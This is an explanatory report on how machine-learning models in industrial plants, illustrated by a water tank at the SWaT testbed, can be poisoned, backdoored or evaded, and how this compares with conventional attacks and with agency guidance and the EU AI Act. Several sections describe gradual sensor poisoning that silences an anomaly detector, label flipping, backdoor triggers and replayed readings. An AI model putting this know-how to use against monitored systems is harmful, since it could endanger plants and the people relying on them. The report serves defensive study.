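# Data poisoning of industrial machine-learning models compared with traditional cyberattacks

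## How industrial systems use machine learning and where it can be attacked

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data rather than rules written by a programmer. Factories, water works and power systems use these models to monitor equipment, predict breakdowns and inspect products, and much of the training data comes from the plant's own sensors. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Anyone who can change the sensor readings, the stored records or the files that hold the finished model may therefore be able to change what the model does.

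A conventional cyberattack targets software, accounts, networks or devices, and it does not depend on a model learning anything. Data poisoning can overlap with conventional attacks, since an intruder may first need a stolen password or an exposed network link. After a poisoning attack, the damage remains in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and the plant may contain no malicious software.

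Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stresses in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that the logic running in OT directly affects the physical world and can harm people and the environment. An error in an OT model can therefore flood a hall or break a pump.

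### From the tank to the model

The example throughout is a water tank that holds raw water at the start of the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes the testbed. The tank has a level sensor, a flow meter on the inlet, a motorised inlet valve and a pump that sends water to the next stage.

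Suppose the sensor measures a level of 650 millimetres. The reading travels over a local network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the level with fixed limits and opens or closes the inlet valve accordingly. It also sends the reading to a supervisory workstation, where engineers program and oversee the PLCs. The operator's screen displays the level, and a database called the historian records it along with other sensor readings and equipment states, every second in SWaT.

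To build a machine-learning model, an engineer exports records for some period from the historian, the database that stores the plant's process measurements. *Securing the ML Lifecycle* (Kempka and Schaad, 2022) describes the usual steps for preparing this data. The engineer looks for outliers, removes noise, chooses which measurements to use, and splits the records into one part for training the model, one for adjusting it and one for testing it. If someone altered the records before the split, the test part may contain the same alteration, and a good test score is then weak evidence that the model is sound.

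The trained model returns to the plant as a model artefact, the set of files that holds its parameters, settings, preprocessing and loading code. Once installed, it receives new readings from the same tank. The PLC acts on a reading at once, and the same reading may help train a model months later.

### What models do in a plant

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, maps the uses of AI in plants. It follows the Purdue model, a common scheme that ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process. The last column below applies each use to the tank.

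| Purdue level | Equipment | Uses of AI listed by CISA | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | Source of training data | The sensor reports the level |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a safe state | A model flags a level that rises while the valve is shut |
| 2 | Supervisory computers, operator screens | Quality control and early signs of equipment trouble | A model warns that the pump moves less water than usual |
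| 3 | Historian and site-wide systems | Predictive maintenance, advice to operators | A model forecasts when the pump will need service |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow planning, joint analysis of plant and office data | A language model drafts the maintenance schedule |

Most models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive and use numerical data, while large language models are used mainly at the business levels. An anomaly detector models normal operation and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. A predictive-maintenance model estimates when a machine will fail. CISA and its partners describe a hypothetical generator whose model uses sensor readings and maintenance records to predict failures 30 days ahead, and they identify the risk that staff will replace equipment too early. A poisoned model could just as easily miss a coming failure, leaving a worn machine in operation.

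Some training data comes from outside the plant rather than from its sensors. Kempka and Schaad describe a manufacturer whose image model recognises several hundred machine parts during assembly. Several dozen suppliers provide the training pictures, so the manufacturer's own access controls protect the pictures only after it receives them.

Models that control equipment directly are less common, and the agencies urge caution with them because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The harm a corrupted model can do depends heavily on whether it controls equipment. A corrupted maintenance forecast does harm only if people act on it or fail to check it. If the corrupted model drives the inlet valve, it can overfill the tank without anyone acting on its output, unless a separate safety device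 stops the inflow.

### Training once and retraining

The simplest approach is to train a model once on stored records and leave it unchanged. To poison such a model, an attacker has to alter the records before training starts. However, an unchanged model becomes inaccurate as pumps wear, filters clog, and managers change production targets. This gradual, legitimate change in the process is called concept drift, and it can cause a detector to raise alarms when the plant is running normally.

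The evidence that drift matters is fairly strong. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites earlier work on two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. Drift made a detector trained on the older data useless, and retraining on newer data solved the problem. The paper also cites a model that predicts the flow of material in an industrial boiler and needs retraining because the boiler's feed varies.

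Many plants have good reason to retrain periodically on live data, and CISA recommends regular updates. Each round of retraining gives anyone who controls a sensor another opportunity to influence the model. One partial safeguard, which Kravchik and colleagues assume in their experiments, is to retrain only on readings that raised no alarm. This keeps out sudden false values but does much less against small, gradual changes, because they look like the drift that retraining is meant to accommodate.

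### How an anomaly detector raises an alarm

Kravchik and colleagues studied a detector that is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short sequence of readings and then rebuilds it. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the rebuilt values are close to the real ones on normal data. The trained network rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong.

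Let *y*ᵢ(*k*) be the reading of sensor *i* at time step *k*, and ŷᵢ(*k*) the value that the model predicts for it. The error at that step is the largest one across all sensors:

*r*(*k*) = maxᵢ | ŷᵢ(*k*) − *y*ᵢ(*k*) |

The detector raises an alarm at time *t* if even the smallest error in a recent window exceeds a threshold τ:

min { *r*(*t* − *W*), …, *r*(*t*) } > τ

The error has to stay above the threshold for the entire window, so a single spike from a faulty sensor will not set off the alarm.

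In this example, readings are scaled from −0.5 to 0.5, the threshold is 0.2, and *W* = 2, which gives a window of three steps. The tank is nearly full, but an attacker makes the sensor report a low level. The errors are 0.31, 0.33 and 0.32 for the level, and 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 for the inflow. The level has the largest error at each step, and the smallest of those three errors, 0.31, is above the threshold, so the alarm sounds. If the largest error at the second step had been only 0.12, the smallest would have been below the threshold and the alarm would not have sounded.

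A lower threshold catches subtler attacks but produces more false alarms, and a longer window filters out brief disturbances but misses short attacks. False alarms are also a safety concern. CISA warns that they distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns.

### The SWaT dataset and how researchers score detectors

Much of the research on such detectors uses recordings from SWaT. The testbed produces five US gallons of treated water a minute in six stages: intake, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, removal of chlorine with ultraviolet light, reverse osmosis and storage. Goh and colleagues ran it continuously for 11 days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators (the valves, pumps and other devices that act on the process) every second, for a total of 946,722 samples. The testbed operated normally for the first seven days, and they launched 36 attacks during the last four, 26 of them on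 a single point in a single stage. The *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page of iTrust, the university's cyber security research centre, lists 41 attacks for the same recording.

In one of these attacks, the researchers tried to make the example tank overflow by shutting off its outlet pump and holding the reported level at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes. The data took nearly two hours to settle. This was a conventional attack in which the team intercepted network messages and changed the sensor values in them. No machine-learning model was involved. The dataset contains no poisoned training records, so researchers who use SWaT to study poisoning have to add their own.

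Unlike simulations, SWaT uses real pumps and real water. Researchers still rely on its data, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) uses them to compare eleven detectors. But seven days of normal operation cannot show how a plant changes between summer and winter. Those days also include the start-up from empty tanks, when the raw-water tank took about five hours to fill. iTrust later issued a version without the first 30 minutes, during which staff had been draining a tank. Even a carefully made record of normal operation can therefore contain episodes that someone has to find and assess.

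Two measures recur in this research. The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that a detector misses. If it catches 27 of 36 attacks and misses 9, the rate is 25%. The F1 score combines missed attacks with false alarms:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of attacks caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of attacks missed. With 27 attacks caught, 3 false alarms and 9 attacks missed, F1 is 54/66, or 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Some studies count whole attacks and others count single seconds of data, so scores are comparable only when the unit is the same.

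A poisoning attack can also succeed with little change in F1. If the attacker makes this detector miss one more attack, the tank overflow, F1 falls only from 0.82 to 0.80. An engineer would probably attribute that drop to chance.

### Five ways to attack the model

*Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, sorts attacks on industrial models by when they happen. Poisoning happens before the model goes into use, and evasion happens afterwards. This distinction is less clear when a model is retrained, because it can then be poisoned while in use. It also helps to sort attacks by what the attacker changes.

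In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data. Someone who controls the tank's level sensor reports slightly false values for many days, keeping each change too small to trigger an alarm. The detector retrains on these values and comes to treat a low reported level as normal. When the attacker then reports that a full tank is nearly empty, the error has fallen from 0.31 to, say, 0.15, which is below the threshold. The false reading makes the PLC keep the valve open until the tank overflows, as it would in a plant without any model, and the poisoning only prevents the alarm.

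Model poisoning changes the parameters directly. An intruder on the server that runs the detector replaces the detector's parameters with ones that accurately rebuild the false low level. The historian's records remain correct, so an audit of the training data would find nothing. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of such attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes model poisoning as most prevalent in the supply chain and in federated learning, in which several sites build a shared model by sending in parameter updates.

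A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. The tank's detector might catch every false level reading in testing but raise no alarm when the inlet valve opens and closes in one unusual rhythm. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data or the model's parameters. The first route is difficult because the attacker must influence the training data and later the live input, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

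An evasion attack changes the model's input but not the model. The attacker reports a false level and adjusts the inflow reading to match, so that the two look consistent and the error stays small. According to Kravchik and colleagues, this can be very hard for an attacker who controls only some of the sensors and wants a large physical effect. They see this difficulty as a motive for poisoning the detector first.

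An attack that hides malicious code in a model artefact does not depend on the model learning anything. For example, when engineers install an updated detector for the tank, code hidden among its files can open a connection to the attacker as the server loads it. The detector may still work perfectly. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as model poisoning, but for a defender it is closer to a conventional cyberattack, because a scanner can look for hostile instructions in the files, while altered parameters are only different numbers and contain no instructions to find.

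### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists describe the harm from all such attacks in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that a system works when people need it. Vassilev and colleagues apply nearly the same scheme to machine learning, but note that people in that field tend to say "privacy" instead of "confidentiality".

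Poisoning that makes a detector miss the overflowing tank compromises the detector's integrity. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a 2025 paper on malware detectors, likewise classes any attack that raises the false-negative rate as an integrity attack. Poisoning that causes so many false alarms that operators switch the detector off compromises availability. An attacker breaches confidentiality by copying the historian's records or by repeatedly querying the model to work out its parameters, which Kim and colleagues call extraction.

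Confidentiality often comes first in office networks. In OT, according to NIST, safety usually comes first, followed by integrity and availability, and then confidentiality. At the tank, a false water level can cause a flood, while a stranger who learns the true level can do little damage. Confidentiality still matters, however, because a leak of plant records or model files can give an attacker what they need to poison the model later. In the experiments by Kravchik and colleagues, the attacker knows the sensors' past values and the detector's parameters.

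## How security agencies, standards and laws classify poisoning

Security agencies, standards bodies and lawmakers all treat data poisoning as a security problem, but they differ on how much of it is new. Much of the difference comes from the word "conventional", which can mean three things when people apply it to poisoning. It can mean that the harm is familiar, because poisoning damages a property that security specialists already protect, usually integrity. It can mean that the access is familiar, because the attacker reaches the data or the model with a stolen password or through an exposed network link. Or it can mean that familiar remedies, such as passwords, encryption and digital signatures, are enough to stop the attack.

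Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If an intruder logs in to the historian with a stolen password and changes a month of records for the raw-water tank, the harm and the access are both familiar, and better login controls would probably have prevented the attack. The manufacturer's image model, however, learns from pictures that several dozen suppliers send in. If one supplier sends doctored pictures, the model's integrity suffers just as much, but the supplier has not broken into anything and the manufacturer's login controls have worked as intended.

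### Two meanings of integrity

The claim about harm has the widest support, but it depends on what integrity means. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document takes its definition of integrity from the US intelligence community. In general, integrity is the degree to which people can trust data because of its origin, history and agreement with the rules that govern it. For data in transit, it is the degree to which nobody has unexpectedly changed the data on the way.

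The doctored pictures fail the broad definition of integrity but meet the narrow one, because they arrive exactly as the supplier sent them. Most conventional integrity controls test only the narrow definition. For example, a cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Comparing hashes can show that the contents have changed, but not whether they were sound to begin with. So although poisoning is an integrity attack, integrity controls won't necessarily catch it.

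### How NIST and MITRE sort the attacks

In their catalogue for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Many AI systems are also open to attacks that resemble traditional ones, such as a break-in on the server that runs the model, but they leave those to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. They count poisoning as a statistical attack, although the harms it causes have names familiar from traditional cybersecurity.

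The catalogue gives each type of attack an identifier and groups attacks mainly by the harm they cause. Poisoning appears under both availability and integrity. Availability poisoning degrades a model on nearly all inputs until it is useless. Backdoors and targeted poisoning, which changes the output for a few chosen inputs, count as integrity violations.

Industrial detectors do not fit this scheme neatly. Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of detectors that retrain on plant data as an availability attack, yet the aim they describe is to let real attacks go unnoticed. The attack fits at least as well under their definition of an integrity violation, which is interference that makes a model produce the predictions an adversary wants. They note that availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance scores. An engineer who relied on the label might therefore expect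 a poisoned tank detector to score badly, but the F1 score barely moved in the overflow example.

A further category, supply-chain attacks, is defined by the route of an attack rather than its harm, so model poisoning has three identifiers, under availability, integrity and supply chain. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues has also carried a notice of an error on the catalogue page where the list of identifiers begins. A plant that uses the identifiers in contracts or risk registers would do well to include the names too.

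The catalogue offers little support for the claim about access. It lists six capabilities an attacker may have, such as control over part of the training data, the model's parameters or the source code, but it does not classify how attackers obtain them. None of its three real incidents involved a break-in, which shows that poisoning need not begin with one. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 by talking to it. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered samples of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files. In each case the developers kept updating the model on whatever the public sent in. A plant does not train its detectors on contributions from strangers, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often attackers will poison industrial models.

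Vassilev and colleagues recommend access controls and provenance records to reduce the risk of targeted poisoning, which they consider very hard to defend against. Scanning model artefacts for known vulnerabilities also helps with some supply-chain risks, but in their view "new approaches are required" to detect vulnerabilities introduced by model poisoning. They also note that cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, while no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. The evidence for most defences against poisoning comes from experiments, and a new attack may defeat them.

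MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a different kind of catalogue called ATLAS. It is modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK, which many security teams use to describe ordinary intrusions, and sorts techniques by the step of an attack they serve. Its techniques include poisoning training data and compromising the AI supply chain, the latter used to gain initial access. An analyst can therefore describe a stolen password, a change to the historian and a poisoned detector as one sequence. This fits the claim about access better than NIST's grouping does, because it puts the poisoning next to the intrusion that made it possible, but it isn't evidence that the same defences work against all the attacks ATLAS describes.

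### What the agencies say about old and new risks

Agencies from eight countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), produced *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide to AI supply chains. The guide links each risk to NIST's identifiers, and the links show which attacks the agencies consider distinct. All the identifiers below begin with "NISTAML".

| Risk in the guide | NIST identifiers | Where NIST places them |
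|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 | Availability and integrity |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026, .051 | Availability, integrity and supply chain |
| Malicious code added when someone packages a model (serialisation) | Part of .05 | Supply chain |
| Malware hidden in a model's parameters or metadata | Part of .05 | Supply chain |
| Evasion | .022, .025 | Integrity |
| Low-quality or biased data | None | Not an intentional attack |

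Data poisoning and malicious serialisation share no identifier, which matches the practical difference between corrupted data and hostile code. The separation is less clear for model poisoning. Its identifier, .051, is a subdivision of .05, which covers malicious serialisation, and NIST also counts hidden code as model poisoning.

The last row uses intent to separate poisoning from bad data. CISA and its partners use the term more broadly in their guidance on AI in OT, where they ask operators to guard against "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". A faulty sensor that corrupts a training set would count as poisoning under CISA's wording, but not under the definitions in this report and the NCSC-NZ guide. The difference affects any count of poisoning incidents, because an operator who finds bad records may be unable to tell whether anyone put them there on purpose.

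CISA and its partners come closest to calling the whole problem conventional. They write that traditional cybersecurity risks remain in AI systems and that access control, auditing and encryption "still apply". They also describe a class of AI-specific risks, but their example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Poisoning appears later, next to abuse of access rights in a list of data-protection duties, which suggests that they see it largely as a problem of data access. Their statement supports the claim that familiar remedies are necessary, but they do not say that those remedies are enough.

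NCSC-NZ and its partners are more explicit about the limit. They say that conventional data security should continue and that the risks to AI hardware mostly mirror those to other computers. But they warn that hashes and signatures only verify that data matches its source, so they don't detect changes made before publication. They therefore also advise organisations to quarantine, test and filter outside data and, in higher-risk cases, to train several models on different datasets and compare the results. A model trained on poisoned data may give noticeably different answers from the others.

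The guidance from NSA and its partners presents general data-security practices separately from measures specific to machine learning. The ten general practices, which include access control, encryption, secure storage, secure deletion and signatures on every revision, would suit almost any valuable data. The machine-learning measures, such as searching the training set for statistical anomalies, appear in a later chapter on maliciously modified data. The agencies call the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe precise methods for it.

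Two of the agencies' examples are attacks that require no break-in, and a hash check detects only the first. Some public datasets are only lists of links to pictures on other people's websites. When a website's registration expires, an attacker can buy the address and replace the pictures. For one large dataset, enough addresses to poison it cost as little as $60. If the people who compiled the list also recorded a hash of each picture, checking the hashes at download exposes the swap. The second example is Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times. An attacker can make false edits just before a copy, too late for volunteers to remove them, and by one analysis could affect up to 6.5% of the site. A hash check can't detect these edits because the published copy already contains them when it is hashed. The agencies suggest randomising the order in which pages are copied,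 or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

NSA and its partners' advice on telling an attack from drift relies on an assumption from conventional incidents that does not hold in a plant. They suggest that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack, because intruders often want quick and significant effects. Someone who poisons a detector through its retraining has an incentive to work gradually, so an operator who followed this advice would tend to mistake a patient attack on the tank's level sensor for ordinary wear.

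The best support for the claim about access comes from Smith and Ingram (2025), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, they argue that someone who already has access to a system will often find it easier to tamper with the AI component directly than to use the mathematical attacks in academic papers. For example, an intruder on the detector's server can change the parameters without having to calculate a subtle set of poisoned readings. However, Smith and Ingram assume the intruder already has access, and they base their argument on earlier literature and their own experience in the field, not on a count of incidents.

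Smith and Ingram also give a reason to doubt that familiar remedies are enough. Conventional assessments check for intruders who want higher privileges, a route to other machines or data to steal. An intruder targeting the AI may want only to slow it down, flood its operators with false alarms or make it less accurate. Conventional assessments can miss this, even when the intruder got in by ordinary means.

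### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

NIST's catalogue and the agencies' guidance are voluntary, but the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that the Act treats as specific to AI, including data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The Act leaves the choice of measures open.

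The Act's definitions differ from those in technical use. It defines model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. An attack in which an intruder replaces the parameters of a finished detector does not quite fit that definition, though the general duty to resist outside interference would still cover it.

Article 15 also applies to only some industrial models. It covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity and give water-pressure monitoring as an example of what is covered. A model that helps prevent the tank from overflowing could qualify, but a detector that only looks for cyberattacks on it probably would not. A maintenance forecast would qualify only if safety depended on it.

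Under the original timetable, these duties applied from 2 August 2026 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Unless the Parliament and the member states have accepted that delay, Article 15 already binds suppliers of safety models to waterworks and power grids.

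### Whether a poisoned model counts as a vulnerability

Security teams learn of most software flaws through public catalogues. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each flaw in a particular product, and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the general types of mistake behind such flaws. Flaws in the code around an AI model fit easily into both. Smith and Ingram cite CVE-2023-29374, which let attackers run arbitrary code through a flaw in LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software. CWE has an entry for software that loads untrusted files unsafely, the weakness that malicious model files exploit.

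Behaviour that a model has learned from poisoned data is harder to classify. There is a precedent for including it in the CVE programme, which in 2024 gave an identifier to a backdoor deliberately planted in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. A popular pre-trained model with a backdoor is similar because it has a name and a version, many organisations may have installed it, and all of them need to know to remove it.

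The comparison fails for a detector that one plant has retrained on its own corrupted readings. Only one copy exists, no vendor can issue a patch, and nobody outside the plant would have any use for a CVE identifier. Security teams would normally call this an incident rather than a vulnerability, because it is the result of an attack. The underlying weakness, that a model learns whatever its data contains, applies to machine learning as a whole rather than to one product. Poisoning is also harder to prove than a software flaw. A researcher who reports a software flaw can usually point to the faulty lines of code, but a model's odd response may come from poisoning, poor data or chance. A scanner that compares a plant's installed software with known CVE entries can therefore find an unsafe model loader, but it will not find a detector poisoned on site.

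### Sherman's objection and how far the agencies share it

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Sherman (2025) disputes the claim about remedies more directly than any of the agencies do. Sherman nonetheless warns that treating AI as a special case leads people to overlook decades of good practice. He divides the data side of the AI supply chain into seven components, including training data, testing data and model weights (another name for parameters), and compares the risks to each with existing security standards. He finds that most of the risks, such as theft and leakage, are ordinary data risks with ordinary remedies. The two exceptions are poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks.

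Suppose an organisation collects training data from the internet. Integrity controls on the transfer reveal changes made after collection began, and encryption and access control protect the stored copy from tampering. But if someone poisoned the data before the organisation collected it, these controls protect the poisoned version. An attacker can also build a backdoor into the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), where even a perfect check of the training data would miss it. Sherman concludes that organisations need to filter data for poisoned examples and test how networks behave, and should ask suppliers to show that they do the same.

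The report's summary overstates this. It says that access controls and encryption "would not appropriately mitigate" the poisoning of training data, without distinguishing when the poisoning happens. Sherman's own analysis does make that distinction, and lists poisoning among the risks to stored data that access control can reduce. The timing matters a great deal in a plant, because much of the training data spends months in a historian that the plant controls. The distinction applies to industrial models as follows.

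| Attack | How the attacker gets in | What familiar controls do | What else the plant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters stored tank records | Stolen password | Access control can block the change, and an earlier hash reveals it | Little, if the hash predates the change |
| Someone replaces the detector's parameters on its server | Intrusion | Access control can block the change, and comparison with the approved file reveals it | Little, if the approved file is sound |
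| A supplier sends doctored pictures | Normal delivery | A signature confirms only who sent them | Inspection of the pictures themselves |
| A vendor supplies a model with a backdoor | Normal purchase | A signature confirms only who supplied it | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| A sensor reports slightly false levels for weeks | Access to the sensor or its network | Network security may keep the attacker out, but the historian faithfully stores any false values that arrive | Comparison with other physical measurements |

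The agencies' position is consistent with every row of the table. CISA and its partners say that familiar controls still apply, and the first two attacks show why a plant still needs them. Sherman says that these controls leave a gap, and NCSC-NZ and its partners describe the same gap when they warn that a hash verifies data only against its source. The table conflicts only with a stronger claim, which none of them makes, that a plant with good passwords, encryption and signatures has dealt with poisoning.

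This guidance is less helpful on the false sensor readings. NSA and its partners conclude that those who train models must address poisoning "from a supply chain perspective", and Sherman advises organisations to know their suppliers. When the training data comes from the plant's own tank, there is no outside supplier to vet or ask for a certificate. The filters Sherman recommends are also weakest here, because they look for records that stand out from the rest.

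## How attackers reach training data, and how conventional attacks falsify readings

A reading from the raw-water tank passes through several devices, files and people before it is used to train a model, and an attacker can falsify it at each stage. Some stages require an ordinary intrusion, but at others a technician, a supplier or a partner company can falsify the reading without breaking in.

### From the sensor to the historian

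The first point of entry is the level sensor or the cable that links it to the PLC. Someone standing beside the tank can miscalibrate the sensor or interfere with its signal. This takes physical access, which a stolen password does not provide but employees and maintenance contractors often have. Sensors with their own network connection are easier to reach remotely. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) points out that many connected industrial devices ship with default passwords and little built-in security. A false value that enters here is hard to find later because the PLC, the operator's screen and the historian all receive the same number.

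To falsify readings at the PLC, an intruder needs a network route to the controller and software that can program it. Attacks in 2026 showed that ordinary intruders can get both. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies, describes intruders who tampered with the project files that hold a controller's program and altered the data on operators' displays, causing disruption and financial losses. In August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, 2026).

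The group CyberAv3ngers has moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, traces the group's attacks on water and energy organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom. The group relied on PLCs that anyone could reach from the internet. IntelFusions' summary of the research, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), reports that the group needed no custom malware and probably connected with standard engineering software, so its traffic could pass for authorised work.

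MITRE's ATT&CK for ICS, the industrial counterpart of its ATT&CK catalogue, has names for these steps. "Internet Accessible Device" covers entry through a device exposed to the internet, "Modify Program" covers changes to the controller's logic, and "Spoof Reporting Message" covers false readings sent to other systems. If an intruder spoofs the tank's level for several weeks while the historian is recording, the false values may end up in a training set, whether or not the intruder intended it. But an intruder who changes only what the operator's screen displays does not alter the historian's records, so training data taken from them is not poisoned.

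To alter the historian directly, an attacker needs an account that can write to the database or administrator rights on its server, and can get either through an ordinary intrusion. Most staff only need to read the records, so in a well-run plant a thief with their passwords could copy the data but not change it. An attacker with write access can rewrite a year of records in an afternoon, whereas false readings from a compromised sensor accumulate only in real time. But backups and shift logs may still contain the true values.

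### Exports, labels and maintenance logs

When an engineer exports records from the historian to train a model, the historian's access controls no longer protect the copy. It may sit on a laptop or in a shared folder for weeks. An attacker who has compromised the engineer's workstation, perhaps with a malicious email attachment, can edit the file there. Someone could detect the change by comparing the file with the true readings, which the historian still holds, but they would have to think to check.

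Attackers can also leave the readings alone and alter the metadata, which describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected. NSA and its partners warn about such changes. If an intruder changes the recorded unit for the tank's level from millimetres to centimetres, the preparation software may multiply every correct reading by ten. A small change to a calibration factor would be harder to notice than an error that large.

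Many predictive-maintenance models also need labels for what each stretch of data represents. For the tank's pump, a label might mark the 30 days before a breakdown as "failing". An attacker who changes such labels to "healthy" trains the model to classify the warning signs as healthy, even though every sensor reading remains correct. Smith and Ingram describe this technique, called label flipping, and cite research in which false labels alone were enough to plant a backdoor.

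Labels often come from maintenance logs. An intruder would need an account on the maintenance system to alter them, but a technician can enter a false cause of failure during routine work. Such entries can be hard to spot because honest records are often inconsistent. Chigullapally and colleagues give the example of a factory with five years of logs in which technicians described the same pump problem in different words. An anomaly detector needs fewer labels, but someone still has to decide that the training period was normal. If that person overlooks an attack, the detector learns it as part of normal operation.

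### Vendors, outside datasets and shared training

Some training data is never under the plant's control. A pump manufacturer might gather readings from hundreds of customers in its cloud and use them to train a single model to predict failures. An attacker needs access to the manufacturer's systems, or to those of a customer whose readings feed the model, to poison it. An ordinary intrusion can provide that access, but it happens at another company, where the plant's security staff cannot detect it. NCSC-NZ and its partners add that a provider can pass on weaknesses from its own suppliers or from computers its customers share.

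Vendors can also expose the plant's equipment. Brian Proctor, head of the industrial security-testing company Frenos, told Greig that most operators with exposed PLCs do not know about the exposure, because an outside vendor created it.

An attacker may not need to break into any system to poison a public dataset, as with the expired web addresses that anyone can buy. Smith and Ingram explain that organisations accept the risk because collecting and labelling enough data is expensive, so most rely on public or commercial collections. Data gathered automatically from across the web is even harder to check. NSA and its partners note that such data has no trusted curator and no original version to compare with. They suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. That might work for photographs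 of a common valve, but it is little use for a part that only one supplier makes.

In federated training, an attacker needs to control only one participating site. An outsider can get that control through an ordinary intrusion at the least secure site, and a dishonest participant already has it. Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, measured what one participant could do. Their shared detector used data from 247 computers to learn which programs normally start which others, and it treated rare pairings as suspicious. Each computer sent a table of counts, and the tables together covered about 22.5 million events from one day.

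The researchers played an attacker who controlled one computer and wanted the detector to accept a particular rare pairing. They first inflated that pairing's count by an amount calculated from the previous totals, which worked about half the time. When they added a 20% margin to allow for what the other computers might report, it worked every time. They also tried adding other rare pairings so that the target seemed less unusual by comparison. In one case, 9,047 false events lowered the target's suspicion category from 50 to 30 (higher numbers are more suspicious). That is a contamination budget (poisoned records as a share of the clean training set) of 0.04%.

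The resulting change in the model looked like ordinary drift. A larger attack, with 345,466 false events, moved another pairing from category 40 to category 10, but it shifted the detector's thresholds so much that monitoring them would have caught it. The detector was a simple statistical model for office-style computers, so these percentages are a poor guide to neural networks trained on data from pumps and valves. Still, the experiment shows that one participant among hundreds can poison a model.

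### Stuxnet's replayed readings

Attackers falsified industrial readings long before plants used machine-learning models that could be poisoned. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, used previously unknown software flaws to take over the programmable logic controllers that ran uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. Chigullapally and colleagues cite it as an attack that caused physical destruction while evading detection.

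The worm concealed the sabotage partly by replaying old readings. It recorded them while the equipment was running normally, then changed the commands to the machines and sent the recorded values to the monitoring systems, so the operators saw normal operation. ATT&CK for ICS calls this kind of deception "Manipulation of View".

An attacker could record an hour of levels around 650 millimetres in the tank, then hold the inlet valve open and play the recording back while the tank overflowed. The replayed values would not trigger a fixed-limit alarm, and might not trigger an anomaly detector, because they came from normal operation. However, sensor noise almost never repeats exactly, so software can look for replays by searching for identical stretches of data. The attacker also has to replay every related measurement, since a true reading from a separate flow meter would contradict the recorded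 level.

### False data injection in power grids

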